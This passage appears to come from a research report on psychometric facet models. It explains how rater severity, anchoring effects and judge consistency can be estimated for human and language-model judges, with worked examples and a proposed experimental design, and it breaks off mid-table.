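To turn these log-odds into probabilities, we give the score 0 a weight of 1. Each later score's weight is the previous score's weight multiplied by e² for the first step, e¹ for the second and e⁰ for the third. The weights are 1, 7.39, 20.09 and 20.09. Dividing each by their sum, 48.56, gives the probabilities in the middle column. For a rater of severity 1, every step's log-odds are one lower.

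| Score | Rater of severity 0 | Rater of severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| 2 | 41.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 | 41.4% | 13.4% |
| Expected score | 2.22 | 1.50 |

The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The harsher rater would score this response 0.72 points lower on average.

Working backwards from a rater's average score gives an adjusted score. Suppose the rater of severity 1 has scored a response many times and the average is 1.50. Only a quality of 1 predicts that average from this rater. A rater of severity 0 would give that response an average of 2.22, so 2.22 is the adjusted score. Psychometricians call this a fair score, which is the expected score from a rater of average severity.

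Severity is constant in logits but not in points, so adding 0.72 points to all of the harsh rater's scores would not work. A response of quality 4 has an expected score of 2.95 from the rater of severity 0 and 2.87 from the rater of severity 1. The difference is only 0.08 because both scores are close to the top of the scale.

### What adjustment does to examination marks

In the Council of Europe chapter, Eckes applies the model to essays from an exam in German as a foreign language. Eighteen trained raters scored the essays of 307 candidates on three criteria, using a four-level scale from 2 to 5. The raters' severity ranged over 4.64 logits, about a third of the range of the candidates' proficiency. An average essay would get 3.00 from the harshest rater and 4.23 from the most lenient. The table shows four candidates.

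| Candidate | Raters | Average mark | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | The two harshest | 4.33 | 4.84 |
| 032 | The two harshest | 3.50 | 4.09 |
| 230 | Two lenient raters | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| 213 | One harsh, one lenient | 3.83 | 3.88 |

Fair scores and average marks correlated at 0.96 across all candidates, but 53 candidates (17.3%) would have received a different final level, 41 lower and 12 higher. Candidate 230 had a higher average mark than candidate 032 but a much lower fair score. Candidate 213's raters were two levels apart, but their severities cancelled out, so the adjustment changed almost nothing.

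Eckes says these changes prevent misclassification, but the analysis has no independent measure of proficiency to test that. Some of the changes are also uncertain. Candidate 230's estimated proficiency was 0.4 logits below the boundary between two levels, with a standard error of 0.8, so the candidate could easily belong in the higher level.

Adjustment can matter even more when raters score different parts of a candidate's work. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) analysed a certification examination for technicians who prepare tissue samples. Each of the 287 candidates did 15 tasks, which were divided among three of the 15 judges, who each scored five tasks from 0 to 3. One candidate's marks totalled 25 and another's 33, but their estimated abilities were 0.43 and 0.41 logits, which are practically equal given standard errors of around 0.27. With a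 pass mark of 30, the first candidate would have failed and the second would have passed because different judges scored them.

### A fixed origin and connected raters

As with rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, adding the same number to every quality and every severity leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore have to fix an origin, usually by setting the raters' average severity to 0. They do the same for the criteria and thresholds.

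A fair score corrects for a rater's severity only relative to the panel. It does not remove severity that the whole panel shares, which only a linking set can reveal.

Fixing the origin isn't enough if the raters fall into groups that share no responses. In the grid below, judges A and B score only responses 1 and 2, and judges C and D score only responses 3 and 4. The numbers are average scores over many ratings, with the same scale and thresholds as before.

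| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2.22 | 1.50 | | |
| Response 2 | 1.50 | 0.78 | | |
| Response 3 | | | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Response 4 | | | 0.78 | 0.33 |

At least two explanations fit these scores perfectly:

| | Severity of A, B, C, D | Quality of responses 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| C and D are harsher than A and B | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, −1, 0, −1 |
| Responses 3 and 4 are much weaker | 0, 1, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, −2 |

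The average severity is 0 in both rows, and for every response and judge in the same group, quality minus severity is the same in both rows. Response 1 with judge A, for example, gives 0 − (−1) = 1 in the first row and 1 − 0 = 1 in the second. No amount of further scoring within the two groups would show which explanation is right. Having judge C score response 1 would, because the first explanation predicts an average of 1.50 and the second 2.67.

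Raters can be connected indirectly. If raters A and B score some of the same responses, and B and C score others in common, the model can compare A with C. In the German examination, one rater marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups that the model could not compare with one another.

Linking judges through long chains and small overlaps saves work but makes the estimates less precise. *Judging Plans and Facets* (Linacre, 1997) compares plans for 32 candidates who each wrote three essays. Having 12 judges read every essay takes 1,152 ratings. A minimal plan takes 96, because one judge reads each essay and judges are linked by reading different essays from the same candidates. This works only if a candidate's ability is the same from one essay to the next. A developer who estimates a separate quality for each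 response can't make that assumption, and needs several judges to score at least some of the same responses.

If the ratings already exist and the groups are unconnected, the analyst has to add an assumption. For example, if responses were assigned to the groups at random, the analyst may reasonably assume that the groups received equally good responses on average.

Language model judges are often cheap enough that each one can score every response. When they all do, the standard model ranks the responses in the same order as their raw averages, because its quality estimate depends only on a response's total score and every total includes the same judges. The model can still estimate how severe each judge is, but adjusting for severity changes the ranking only when the responses don't all have the same judges.

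### Estimating the values

Linacre's program FACETS uses joint maximum likelihood, which estimates all the qualities, severities, difficulties and thresholds together. It starts from rough guesses and adjusts them until the expected total for each response and each rater equals the observed total.

Suppose two raters with known severities of 0 and 1 both give a response a 2, for a total of 4. At a quality of 1, the model predicts ratings of 2.22 and 1.50, which total only 3.72. Raising the quality to 1.21 brings the predicted total to 4, so the quality estimate is 1.21 and the fair score is 2.34. The standard error is about 0.87 logits, and moving the estimate that far either way gives fair scores from about 1.8 to 2.7, so an adjustment based on two ratings is rough.

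Joint estimation is known to leave errors in estimates such as severity that don't disappear as the data grow, because each new response adds another quality to estimate. These errors can be large, as with judges A and B, who disagreed on 40 of 100 responses. Joint estimation places each disputed response halfway between the two severities. To match A's 75% pass rate on these responses, it must make A 1.10 logits more lenient than the halfway point and B 1.10 logits harsher. The estimated difference is then 2.20 logits, twice the correct value.

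The error is largest with two ratings per response and shrinks as the number of ratings grows. Eckes reports that some psychometricians consider it negligible for many practical purposes. The R package *sirt* (described in *sirt-package*) offers corrections for the bias in the ordinary Rasch model.

Conditional maximum likelihood avoids the problem by using comparisons in which quality cancels out, such as the count of disagreements. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids it by treating the qualities of the responses as a sample from a distribution, usually a normal one. It first estimates the mean and spread of that distribution, and only then the quality of each response. The estimates can be less accurate if the assumed distribution is wrong, for example when half the responses are excellent and the rest are nearly worthless.

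Bayesian estimation starts with a prior distribution for every value, which describes what is plausible before seeing the ratings, and updates it with the data. This gives a range of plausible values for each quality and severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) also lets the data determine the shape of the quality distribution. Panels of language model judges are often small. For a small panel, such as five raters, the paper advises against estimating a population of raters and recommends a separate prior for each rater instead.

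### Checking whether the model fits

An analyst can compare each rating with the model's prediction. The standardised residual is

z = (observed score − expected score) / √w,

where w is the variance that the model expects for that rating. Outfit is the average of z² over all of a rater's scores. Infit is a weighted average, Σwz² / Σw, which gives less weight to ratings that the model considers almost certain. Both should be close to 1. Higher values mean that the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, and lower values mean that the rater is more predictable. Linacre treats 0.5 to 1.5 as acceptable, while others prefer a narrower range of about 0.7 to 1.3.

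A single very unexpected score raises outfit much more than infit. A rater of severity 0 should almost always give a response of quality 3 a score of 3, and the expected score is 2.87. If the rater gives it 0, z is about −8 and z² is about 65. If the rater's other 19 ratings are unremarkable, each with z² = 1 and w = 0.75, the outfit is 4.2 but the infit is only 1.6. A high outfit with a moderate infit therefore suggests a few strange scores rather than general unreliability.

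Neither statistic detects severity. The harshest rater in the German examination had an infit of 0.93 because that rater was consistently harsh.

Infit can also miss centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. If some criteria are very easy and others very hard, the model predicts high scores on the easy ones and low scores on the hard ones. A rater who gives middling scores on all of them departs from these predictions, so infit rises above 1. Analysts have often taken a low infit as a sign of centrality, since scores near the middle look unusually predictable, and they would miss this rater. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, simulated raters with known degrees of centrality and found that infit gave inconsistent results, and misleading ones when the criteria differed greatly in difficulty.

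Three other measures worked better, especially with many candidates and many criteria. The first is the standard deviation of the rater's scores, and the second is the correlation between expected scores and residuals. For example, if the expected scores are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and the rater averages 1, 1.5 and 2, the residuals are +0.5, 0 and −0.5, and the correlation is −1. The third is the spread of the rater's own thresholds, which are further apart when the rater uses the middle scores for a wide range of quality.

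Jin and Eckes also fitted a model that multiplies the thresholds by a centrality weight, ωⱼ, for each rater. In the worked example, a weight of 3 would change the thresholds from −1, 0 and 1 to −3, 0 and 3. The rater of severity 0 would then have a 9% chance of giving a 3 to a response of quality 1, down from 41%. In their earlier work, including centrality in the model changed candidates' ranks by an average of about five places in a writing test and three in a speaking test.

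Separation reliability measures whether the differences between estimates are larger than their errors:

separation reliability = (observed variance − average error variance) / observed variance.

If the estimated qualities of a set of responses have a variance of 1.0 and the average error variance is 0.2, the reliability is 0.8. A high value is desirable for responses, because it means they can be distinguished by their ratings, but undesirable for raters, because it means their severities really differ. The raters in the German examination had a separation reliability of 0.98.

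Thresholds can reveal a problem with the scale itself. They normally rise with the score, so that each score is the most likely one over some range of quality. If the threshold for reaching 1 is at +1 logit and the threshold for reaching 2 is at −1, a score of 1 is not the most likely result at any quality. Such disordered thresholds suggest that raters don't use the categories as intended. In a survey on hate speech, a question about genocide had miscalibrated thresholds, and the designers reduced its five answer options to two. Sachdeva and Boudol found disordered thresholds even on questions where language models largely agreed. Psychometricians disagree about how serious disordered thresholds are, because the model doesn't mathematically require ordered ones.

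All these checks assume that the raters judge independently. If one rater copies another, their agreement makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The same happens with repeated runs of one language model, or with judges built on similar models.

### When the ratings do not fit

When a model fits the data poorly, statisticians normally look for one that describes the data better. Rasch practitioners instead look for a fault in the ratings or the instrument, because in their tradition the model defines what a measurement should look like. The Winsteps account gives bored students and a wrong scoring key as examples. The remedy is to repair the rubric, retrain the rater or leave out the faulty ratings.

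Generalised models instead add terms for the ways in which raters differ. The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which Mignemi and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. In simplified form, their alternative is

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = φⱼ(θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼ − τⱼₖ),

where φⱼ is the rater's discrimination, meaning how sharply the rater's scores respond to quality, and each rater has separate thresholds τⱼₖ. Their full model also lets discrimination differ between criteria and lets a score depend on the response rated just before.

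Linacre and colleagues allowed rater-specific thresholds as early as 1990. Responses can still be compared with these thresholds, because a rater's thresholds cancel when the same rater scores both responses. But comparing raters becomes harder, since a rater can be strict about awarding a 3 and generous about awarding a 1. In the tissue examination, judge C was harsher than judge G when all the judges shared one set of thresholds (0.23 against 0.00 logits), but G was harsher than C with separate thresholds (0.41 against 0.16).

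A many-facet Rasch model can give biased estimates if it ignores that raters are harsher at some score thresholds than at others. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* found this bias in a simulation, in the estimates of both overall severity and the thresholds. A model that included these differences also fitted real essay ratings better, although a better fit alone doesn't prove that its quality estimates were more accurate.

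Letting discrimination vary between judges changes the model more fundamentally. Suppose judges A and B both have a severity of 0 and give only passes and fails, but A's discrimination is 2 and B's is 0.5.

| Quality of the response | A's chance of passing it | B's chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| −1 | 12% | 38% |

B is harsher than A on the good response and more lenient on the poor one, so no single number describes the difference between them. Quality no longer cancels out when the analyst counts their disagreements, and the unweighted total score no longer contains all the information about a response.

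The generalised model uses the ratings more efficiently. It weights each judge's scores in proportion to the judge's discrimination, so A's scores count four times as much as B's in estimating quality. The standard model counts them equally, so a careless judge affects the estimate as much as a careful one. But the generalised model has more values to estimate and so needs more data, which is a serious limit when a panel has scored only a few dozen responses.

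Discrimination also measures how well a judge agrees with the rest of the panel, which isn't always the same as accuracy. If four judges reward long answers and a fifth ignores length, the fifth may get a low discrimination and therefore little weight. A Rasch analysis of the same ratings might flag the fifth judge as misfitting. Neither method can show from the ratings alone that the other four are biased.

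The choice between the two models depends partly on whether the judges can still change. A model that adjusts for misfit could hide faults that someone designing a rubric or choosing a panel needs to find and fix. Weighting judges by their consistency may be more useful when the ratings have already been collected. Fitting both models to the same data shows whether the choice affects any scores.

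### How generalizability theory differs

Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores by source. In the simplest design, every rater scores every response once, and the analysis estimates three variances: one for differences between responses, one for differences in rater severity, and one for everything else, including disagreements between raters about particular responses.

Suppose the variances are 4, 1 and 3. Responses then account for half of the variation in single scores, and severity for an eighth. With n raters drawn at random for each response, the dependability of the average score is

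4 / (4 + (1 + 3)/n).

The reliability is 0.50 with one rater and 0.80 with four. If the same raters score every response and only the ranking matters, their severities don't affect the result, and the reliability with four raters is 4 / (4 + 3/4), or 0.84.

These calculations help a developer decide how many judges and criteria to use. They treat raw scores as evenly spaced and describe the raters as a group. A severity variance of 1 doesn't identify the harsh judge or show how much to add to that judge's scores. Niu and colleagues likewise note that generalizability coefficients summarise the consistency of ratings but can't adjust them for rater effects.

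According to the Winsteps account, the two methods also suit different views of the rater. Many essay-marking programmes want raters to be interchangeable, and use generalizability theory to check that the remaining variation between them is small. Facet models are common in medical examinations, where raters act more like independent experts and whether a candidate passes can depend on who marks the exam.

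## How can an anchoring effect be written into a facet model?

An analyst can write an anchoring effect into a many-facet Rasch model by adding one or more of three terms. A condition term measures how much harsher judges become, on average, when the prompt contains a context anchor. A rater-by-condition term lets this change differ between judges. A slope measures how much scores change for each one-point increase in the anchor. The analyst can separate these terms from quality and severity only if the anchor varies in the right way.

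### A term for the prompt condition

The simplest approach treats the prompt as another facet, with one level for prompts without an anchor and one for prompts with it:

log-odds of the next higher score = θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ − δₚ

Here δₚ is the effect of prompt condition p, and the other terms are those of the standard model. The analyst sets δ to 0 for the plain prompt, so the estimated qualities and severities describe ratings made without an anchor. A positive δ for the anchored prompt means the anchor lowers scores.

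Suppose that, on the 0-to-3 scale from the previous section, a note with a low earlier score lowers the log-odds of each step by 0.5 logits. For a response of quality 1 and a judge of severity 0, the log-odds of the three steps fall from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The table gives the expected scores for this case and two others.

| Response and judge | Plain prompt | With the note | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
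| Quality 1, severity 0 | 2.22 | 1.88 | 0.34 |
| Quality 1, severity 1 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| Quality 3, severity 0 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 0.08 |

As with severity, an effect that is constant in logits produces unequal drops in points. In this model, the change in expected score per logit equals the variance of the predicted scores. That variance is 0.60 in the first row, 0.79 in the second and only 0.13 in the third, where a score of 3 is already very likely. Someone who compared raw drops might wrongly conclude that the note hardly affects good responses and affects the severe judge most.

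A constant effect in logits predicts smaller drops near the top of the scale, but real judges may not follow it. Kapetanovic and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with the drop caused by their note shrinking by about 0.21 points for each point that the plain score lay below the maximum (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41). This estimate became too uncertain to interpret once they allowed for differences between models and types of task.

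### Letting judges differ

A single condition term gives the anchor the same effect on every judge. The eight models in that experiment clearly differed, with average drops ranging from almost zero to 0.7 points. To allow for such differences, known as differential rater functioning, the analyst subtracts a further term, κⱼₚ, which measures how far judge j's reaction to condition p departs from the panel's.

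For example, suppose δ is 0.5, and κ is +0.5 for judge A and −0.5 for judge B. The note makes A one logit harsher and leaves B unaffected. If both have a severity of 0 in the plain prompt, A's expected score for a response of quality 1 falls from 2.22 to 1.50, while B's stays at 2.22. A model with only the condition term would predict 1.88 for both.

The same issue arises when examiners become stricter or more lenient over time. In the Council of Europe chapter, Eckes explains that a facet for time lets the average rating change but still treats each rater's severity as fixed. Identifying which raters drifted requires a rater-by-time term. The usual test divides the estimated term by its standard error, and a result above 2 or below -2 suggests a real departure from the rater's overall severity.

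Eckes used this test to check whether the 18 raters in the German examination treated women and men differently. All the results lay between −0.81 and 0.91, so there was no sign that any rater did so. The raters were less consistent across the three criteria, where 10 of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion had results of at least 2 in absolute value, compared with about three expected by chance.

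The average difference between groups is harder to interpret. Women's estimated proficiency was 0.66 logits higher than men's, but Eckes couldn't tell from the ratings whether the women wrote better or all the raters favoured them, and relied on earlier research in which women did slightly better at writing. A prompt experiment avoids this problem by showing judges the same response in both conditions, so the true difference in quality is zero.

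Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, fitted both kinds of term to language model judges that chose between two answers, A and B:

log-odds of choosing A = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δₚ + κⱼₚ + error

In this equation, qᵢ is the panel's shared preference for answer A in pair i, aⱼ is the judge's discrimination, and bⱼ is the judge's general tendency to choose A. The conditions were changes to the order of the answers and to the rubric, with the original prompt fixed at zero. The fitting method pulls each κ toward zero, so a judge counts as unusual only if the data support it.

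Ba and colleagues used the fitted terms to find verdicts that depended too much on the prompt. In one case, every judge in the panel chose the same answer, but the estimated effect of swapping the answers was larger than for almost any other pair. The human label favoured the other answer.

They calculated the log-odds directly from the probabilities the judges gave each verdict. These logits are not interchangeable with logits estimated from finished scores. On the creative writing text, GPT-4.1's log-odds of starting its score with "5" rather than "4" fell from about 2.5 without the note to below −7.5 with it, yet its average score fell by only 0.64 points. When a judge almost always gives the same answer, a move to the neighbouring score can produce a very large shift in logits.

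An anchor may also change how a judge uses the scale, such as by making it avoid the top score while leaving its other scores alone. A single δ would describe this badly. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a more flexible model that gives each version of a prompt its own thresholds. The paper compares the original prompt with a paraphrase, a version with a typo and a version with a changed line break, but the same model could include a version with an anchor.

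### A slope on the anchor's value

Neither of these terms uses the number in the anchor. To include it, let x be the anchor's value, m the average value used in the experiment, and δⱼ the judge's total condition effect (δₚ + κⱼₚ). The anchored prompt then changes the judge's log-odds by

−δⱼ + λⱼ(x − m),

where λⱼ is the slope. A positive slope means that higher anchors lead to higher scores.

The table shows two judges of severity 0 scoring a response of quality 1. Both have a condition effect of 0.5 logits, and the average anchor is 1. The threshold-like judge has a slope of 0, and the other has a slope of 0.5 logits per point.

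| Score in the note | Threshold-like judge | Judge with a proportional pull |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 2.22 |

The condition term measures the threshold-like response, and the slope measures the proportional pull. An analyst needs both, because a slope of zero could come from a judge whose scores shift sharply with any note or from one whose scores don't shift at all. On the relativity summary, for example, the warning removed GPT-4.1's slope but not the drop, while step-by-step reasoning raised the slope from 0.27 to 0.51 points per point of prior score.

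The anchor's effect may also not be linear. A judge might react only to whether the earlier score was a pass or a fail. Then "no note", "failing score" and "passing score" should be separate conditions. Giving every anchor value its own condition avoids assuming any shape but takes more data. Eckes cites a rule of thumb from Linacre that stable estimates need at least 30 ratings for each element of a facet and at least 10 for each score category.

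The slope term is also limited because it moves strong and weak responses by the same number of logits. A judge that averages its own estimate with the anchor would move them differently. If it gives a weight of 0.2 to an earlier score of 4 out of 10, it lowers a 9 to 8 but raises a 2 to 2.4. Its scores then respond less to quality, so the analyst should let the judge's discrimination differ between conditions. Averaging would also produce larger drops near the top of the scale when anchors are low, a tendency that Kapetanovic and colleagues found.

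### Severity that depends on the previous response

The anchor can also be the response that the rater scored just before. Mignemi and colleagues include this in their dynamic model by letting a rater's severity vary from one subject to the next. For the subject in position t, the extra severity of rater j comes from a normal distribution:

ηⱼₜ ~ Normal(ρⱼ θₜ₋₁, ωⱼ²)

Here θₜ₋₁ is the quality of the previous subject, and ωⱼ² describes how much the rater's severity varies for other reasons. A good performance makes the rater harsher on the next one if ρ is positive (contrast) and more lenient if ρ is negative (assimilation).

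Suppose a rater of severity 0 has a ρ of 0.5. After a response of quality 1, the rater is on average 0.5 logits harsher, which lowers the expected score for another response of quality 1 from 2.22 to 1.88. After a response of quality −1, the rater is on average 0.5 logits more lenient, which raises the expected score for a response of quality 1 to 2.48.

The researchers tested the model on simulated data in which three of five raters scored each of 30 subjects on 30 items. In half of the scenarios, three raters had a ρ of 1, −0.8 or 0.5, and the raters' discrimination changed over the session. In these scenarios, adding the sequence terms reduced the typical error in the quality estimates from 0.89 to 0.75 logits when the subjects formed a single group, and from 1.03 to 0.84 when they formed two. The typical error in ρ was between 0.09 and 0.16 across all scenarios.

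When there were no sequence effects, the unnecessary terms raised the error only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.74 and from 0.85 to 0.86. These tests favour the model, because the simulated raters behaved exactly as it assumes. The improvement came from modelling both the change in discrimination and the influence of the previous subject.

Results on real ratings were much less clear. In one application, 100 people each smelled ten odours in a recorded order and rated how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. The model with sequence terms predicted the ratings slightly better than the model without them. Some raters' estimates of ρ exceeded 1 in absolute value, but their 95% intervals included zero. Ten odours per person are too few to measure an individual's ρ well.

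The other application used ratings of 30 dental students by five examiners in Tokyo. The estimates of ρ ranged from −0.56 to 0.22, and all five intervals included zero. One ran from −2.06 to 0.84, so the data are compatible with no effect or a strong effect in either direction. The dataset didn't record the order in which examiners had watched the students, so the researchers used the order of the entries instead.

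This model uses the estimated quality of the previous response, not a visible score for the response being rated, so it doesn't directly describe a judge that sees an earlier score. A language model judge that scores each response in a fresh prompt can't see the previous response, so its ρ should be zero. The model is more relevant to judges that score several responses in one prompt or conversation.

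Mignemi and colleagues outline an extension in which other variables can influence a rater's severity, and a visible score could be one of them. The extension uses characteristics of the rater, so an analyst would have to adapt it to a score that changes from one rating to the next. It also gives each variable the same effect on all raters, so the analyst would need to let susceptibility to the visible score vary between them. They leave the extension's estimation and identification to future work.

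### Sequence effects in human examiners

Much larger datasets do show sequence effects in human examiners. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* analysed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese entrance examination. For each rating, the researchers calculated the share of the same rater's previous nine scores that were high, meaning 16 or more on a 20-point scale.

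Scores moved toward earlier scores. An essay that followed nine high scores received 1.79 points more, other things being equal, than one that followed none. Such runs were rare, and the difference between following four high scores and following one was about 0.6 points. A computer had distributed the essays at random, so the earlier scores did not predict the next essay's quality.

The effect of going from no high scores to nine ranged from 0.06 to 4.52 points across raters. The 95% interval included zero for only seven of the 88 raters. Raters who were less experienced, harsher or more often in disagreement with their colleagues were more susceptible. Because susceptibility varies this much, a facet model would need a separate slope for each rater.

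Temporary changes in a rater's severity could also explain part of the effect. A rater who was lenient for an hour would give a run of high scores even if no score influenced the next. The researchers report that errors in neighbouring ratings could be treated as independent, which counts against this explanation but may not rule out slow changes in severity.

Other studies described in the paper found contrast. Students gave the same mediocre essays higher scores after marking poor essays than after marking good ones. An analysis of a US medical licensing examination also found contrast, while judges at the 2004 Olympic gymnastics competitions showed assimilation. The paper suggests that assimilation is more likely when the responses are similar and experienced raters work quickly and almost automatically. Because the direction can differ, a model should estimate the sign of the effect rather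 than assume it.

### When the effect merges with quality or severity

An anchoring term in the equation can't always be estimated from the data. If a judge sees an anchor in every prompt, the anchoring effect can't be separated from the judge's severity. A judge with severity 0 and an anchoring effect of 0.5 logits gives the same scores as a judge with severity 0.5 and no anchoring effect. This could easily happen in a pipeline where the second judge always receives the first judge's score. It would help to collect some ratings without that score, but not to collect more ratings from the same pipeline.

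If the anchor is correlated with the quality of the response, its effect is confounded with quality. In a revision loop, for example, weak drafts usually have low earlier scores. A low rating could mean that the response has a quality of 1 logit and the earlier score lowered its rating by 0.5 logits, or that its quality is 0.5 logits and the earlier score had no effect. Assigning the earlier scores at random removes this correlation.

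Random assignment is not enough if every judge sees the same anchor for a given response. Suppose every judge's prompt shows the same low score for a response of quality 1, and this makes each judge 0.5 logits harsher. The judges still agree with each other, so the model estimates a quality of 0.5 and a fair score of 1.88 instead of 2.22. Infit and outfit do not detect the error, and adding judges who see the same low score only makes the wrong estimate look more precise.

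We can still estimate the average effect in this case if notes were assigned to responses at random. Responses with and without a note should then be equally good on average, so the difference between their average estimated qualities measures the effect of the note. This comparison doesn't show how much the note lowered the estimated quality of any particular response. For that, some judges need to rate the same response without the note.

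### Bias that every judge shares

Comparing judges with each other can't reveal a bias that all of them have, such as a shared anchor. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that using several judges, reporting their agreement and reversing the order of the answers all leave such biases in place.

In one example from that paper, language model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The gap may not be entirely bias, because length is a large part of verbosity and the human correlation would also be lower if human ratings were less consistent. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also matched that model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same responses did not. Without the human ratings, the agreement between judges and self-descriptions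 would have looked like evidence that both were right.

Ba and colleagues warn that models with similar training data may agree for the same wrong reason. In cases where at least 80% of the judges chose the same answer, Ba and colleagues' risk score distinguished right from wrong majority verdicts better than four measures based on the judges' uncertainty. It did so even on two benchmarks where the prompt never varied, so the condition terms can't account for all of the improvement.

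An anchoring effect that every judge shares is easier to detect than a shared preference for length, because an experimenter can remove the anchor and compare each judge's ratings with and without it. If a note makes every judge 0.5 logits harsher, the condition term will show the shift, even if the judges agree perfectly in both conditions.

### A design that can estimate the effect

A suitable experiment could adapt the test proposed earlier for reward models, using four judges, 200 responses and six versions of the prompt:

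- the plain prompt
- a note that mentions an earlier score but has an X in place of the number
- a note of similar length and layout with an unrelated number, such as a ticket number
- three notes with an earlier score from the low, middle or high part of the scale

Each judge would score every response once with each version, in separate calls, giving 4,800 ratings. The experimenter would draw the numbers at random for each judge-response pair, so they are independent of quality and differ between judges. The high scores should include passing ones. Some responses should have trusted human scores and serve as the linking set.

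Together, the X and the unrelated number separate several explanations that a single anchored condition would combine.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The note with an X lowers scores as much as the notes with earlier scores | Judges react to the mention of an earlier evaluation |
| The unrelated number has a positive slope | Judges are pulled toward any number in the prompt |
| Only the earlier scores have a positive slope | Judges are pulled toward numbers presented as ratings |
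| Failing scores lower ratings equally, and passing scores do not | Judges react to the earlier failure |

The number of responses matters more than the number of calls. If each rating has a variance of about 0.6, as in the first row of the worked example, then with 200 responses the standard error of the difference between two conditions for one judge is √(2 / (200 × 0.6)), or about 0.13 logits. An effect of 0.5 logits would be easy to detect. With 20 responses, the standard error would be 0.41, and the same effect could be due to chance.

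The facet model's standard errors are calculated as if the note had the same effect on every response, but for Claude-4.5-Sonnet the effect varied widely. The analyst should therefore let the effect vary between responses or calculate the uncertainty by resampling the responses.

If the judges normally score responses in batches, the effect of order needs testing too. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* describes a simple check that compares repeated ratings collected in the same order with repeated ratings collected in a different order. If the ratings change more when the order changes, earlier items are influencing later ones. The check doesn't show whether the influence is assimilation or contrast.

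### Has anyone fitted such a model?

No published study appears to have fitted a facet model to language model judges' scores with and without a context anchor. Ba and colleagues come closest with a model that has both shared and judge-specific condition effects, but they applied it to answer order and rubric wording. Sachdeva and Boudol, who tested nine language models, also studied a rating condition (question order) rather than a visible score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* uses a many-facet model with no term for the prompt.

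The experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues meets most of the requirements, because every judge scored the same texts in each condition and the prior scores were random. An analyst could round the fractional scores into categories and then estimate a condition effect and a slope for each judge, though the slopes would cover only failing scores.

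## What have facet models found in language model raters?

Studies using facet models have found that language models differ widely in severity when they rate the same material. A model's severity can also change with the rubric, the order of the questions and the version of the model. The evidence comes from ratings of essays, social-media comments and news summaries.

### How much severity varies

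The most thorough study is Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting any data. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, and eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English school essays. Each model scored each of its essays three times. The table shows results for six of the models on the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000.

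| Model | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

All twelve correlations with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so they don't reflect the 219-point gap between the harshest and the most lenient model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated slightly better with the human scores than Llama 3.3 70B did, although its average was six times as far from the human average. The total score is the sum of five criteria, each scored in steps of 40 points, so the gap averages 44 points per criterion, which is more than one step.

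Two trained people had scored each English essay, and their averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale. The models' averages were spread over 15–33% of it, depending on the set of essays. That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because eleven raters will normally cover a wider range than two. Comparing standard deviations is fairer, and on that measure the models still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people. Trained people aren't always so close together, though. The 18 raters in the German examination covered 4.64 logits, while Sunkavalli's twelve models covered 2.72. (Logits from separate analyses are only roughly comparable, because the size of the unit depends on how consistent the raters are.)

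*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), an early application to ten older models from ChatGPT 3.5 to DeepSeek R1, also found clear differences. The models and two certified examiners scored 120 texts by 30 American college students of Chinese, giving each text an overall score from 0 to 6. The models' severity ranged from −0.37 logits for ChatGPT 3.5 to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0. Gemini 2.0 was an outlier, since the next harshest model, OpenAI o1, was at 0.50. The two examiners were 0.61 logits apart. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026), warns against ranking the models on such a small sample.

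Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine newer models on ten questions about social-media comments, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. More than 11,000 people had already answered these questions, and their answers set the scale. A high score means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater here is less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to below −1.1 for Llama 3.3 70B.

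In all three studies, most of the models rated the writing more harshly than people did, giving essays lower marks and rating comments as more hateful.

### How much of the variation is severity?

Sunkavalli used generalizability theory to divide the variation in the Portuguese scores by source.

| Source of variation | Share |
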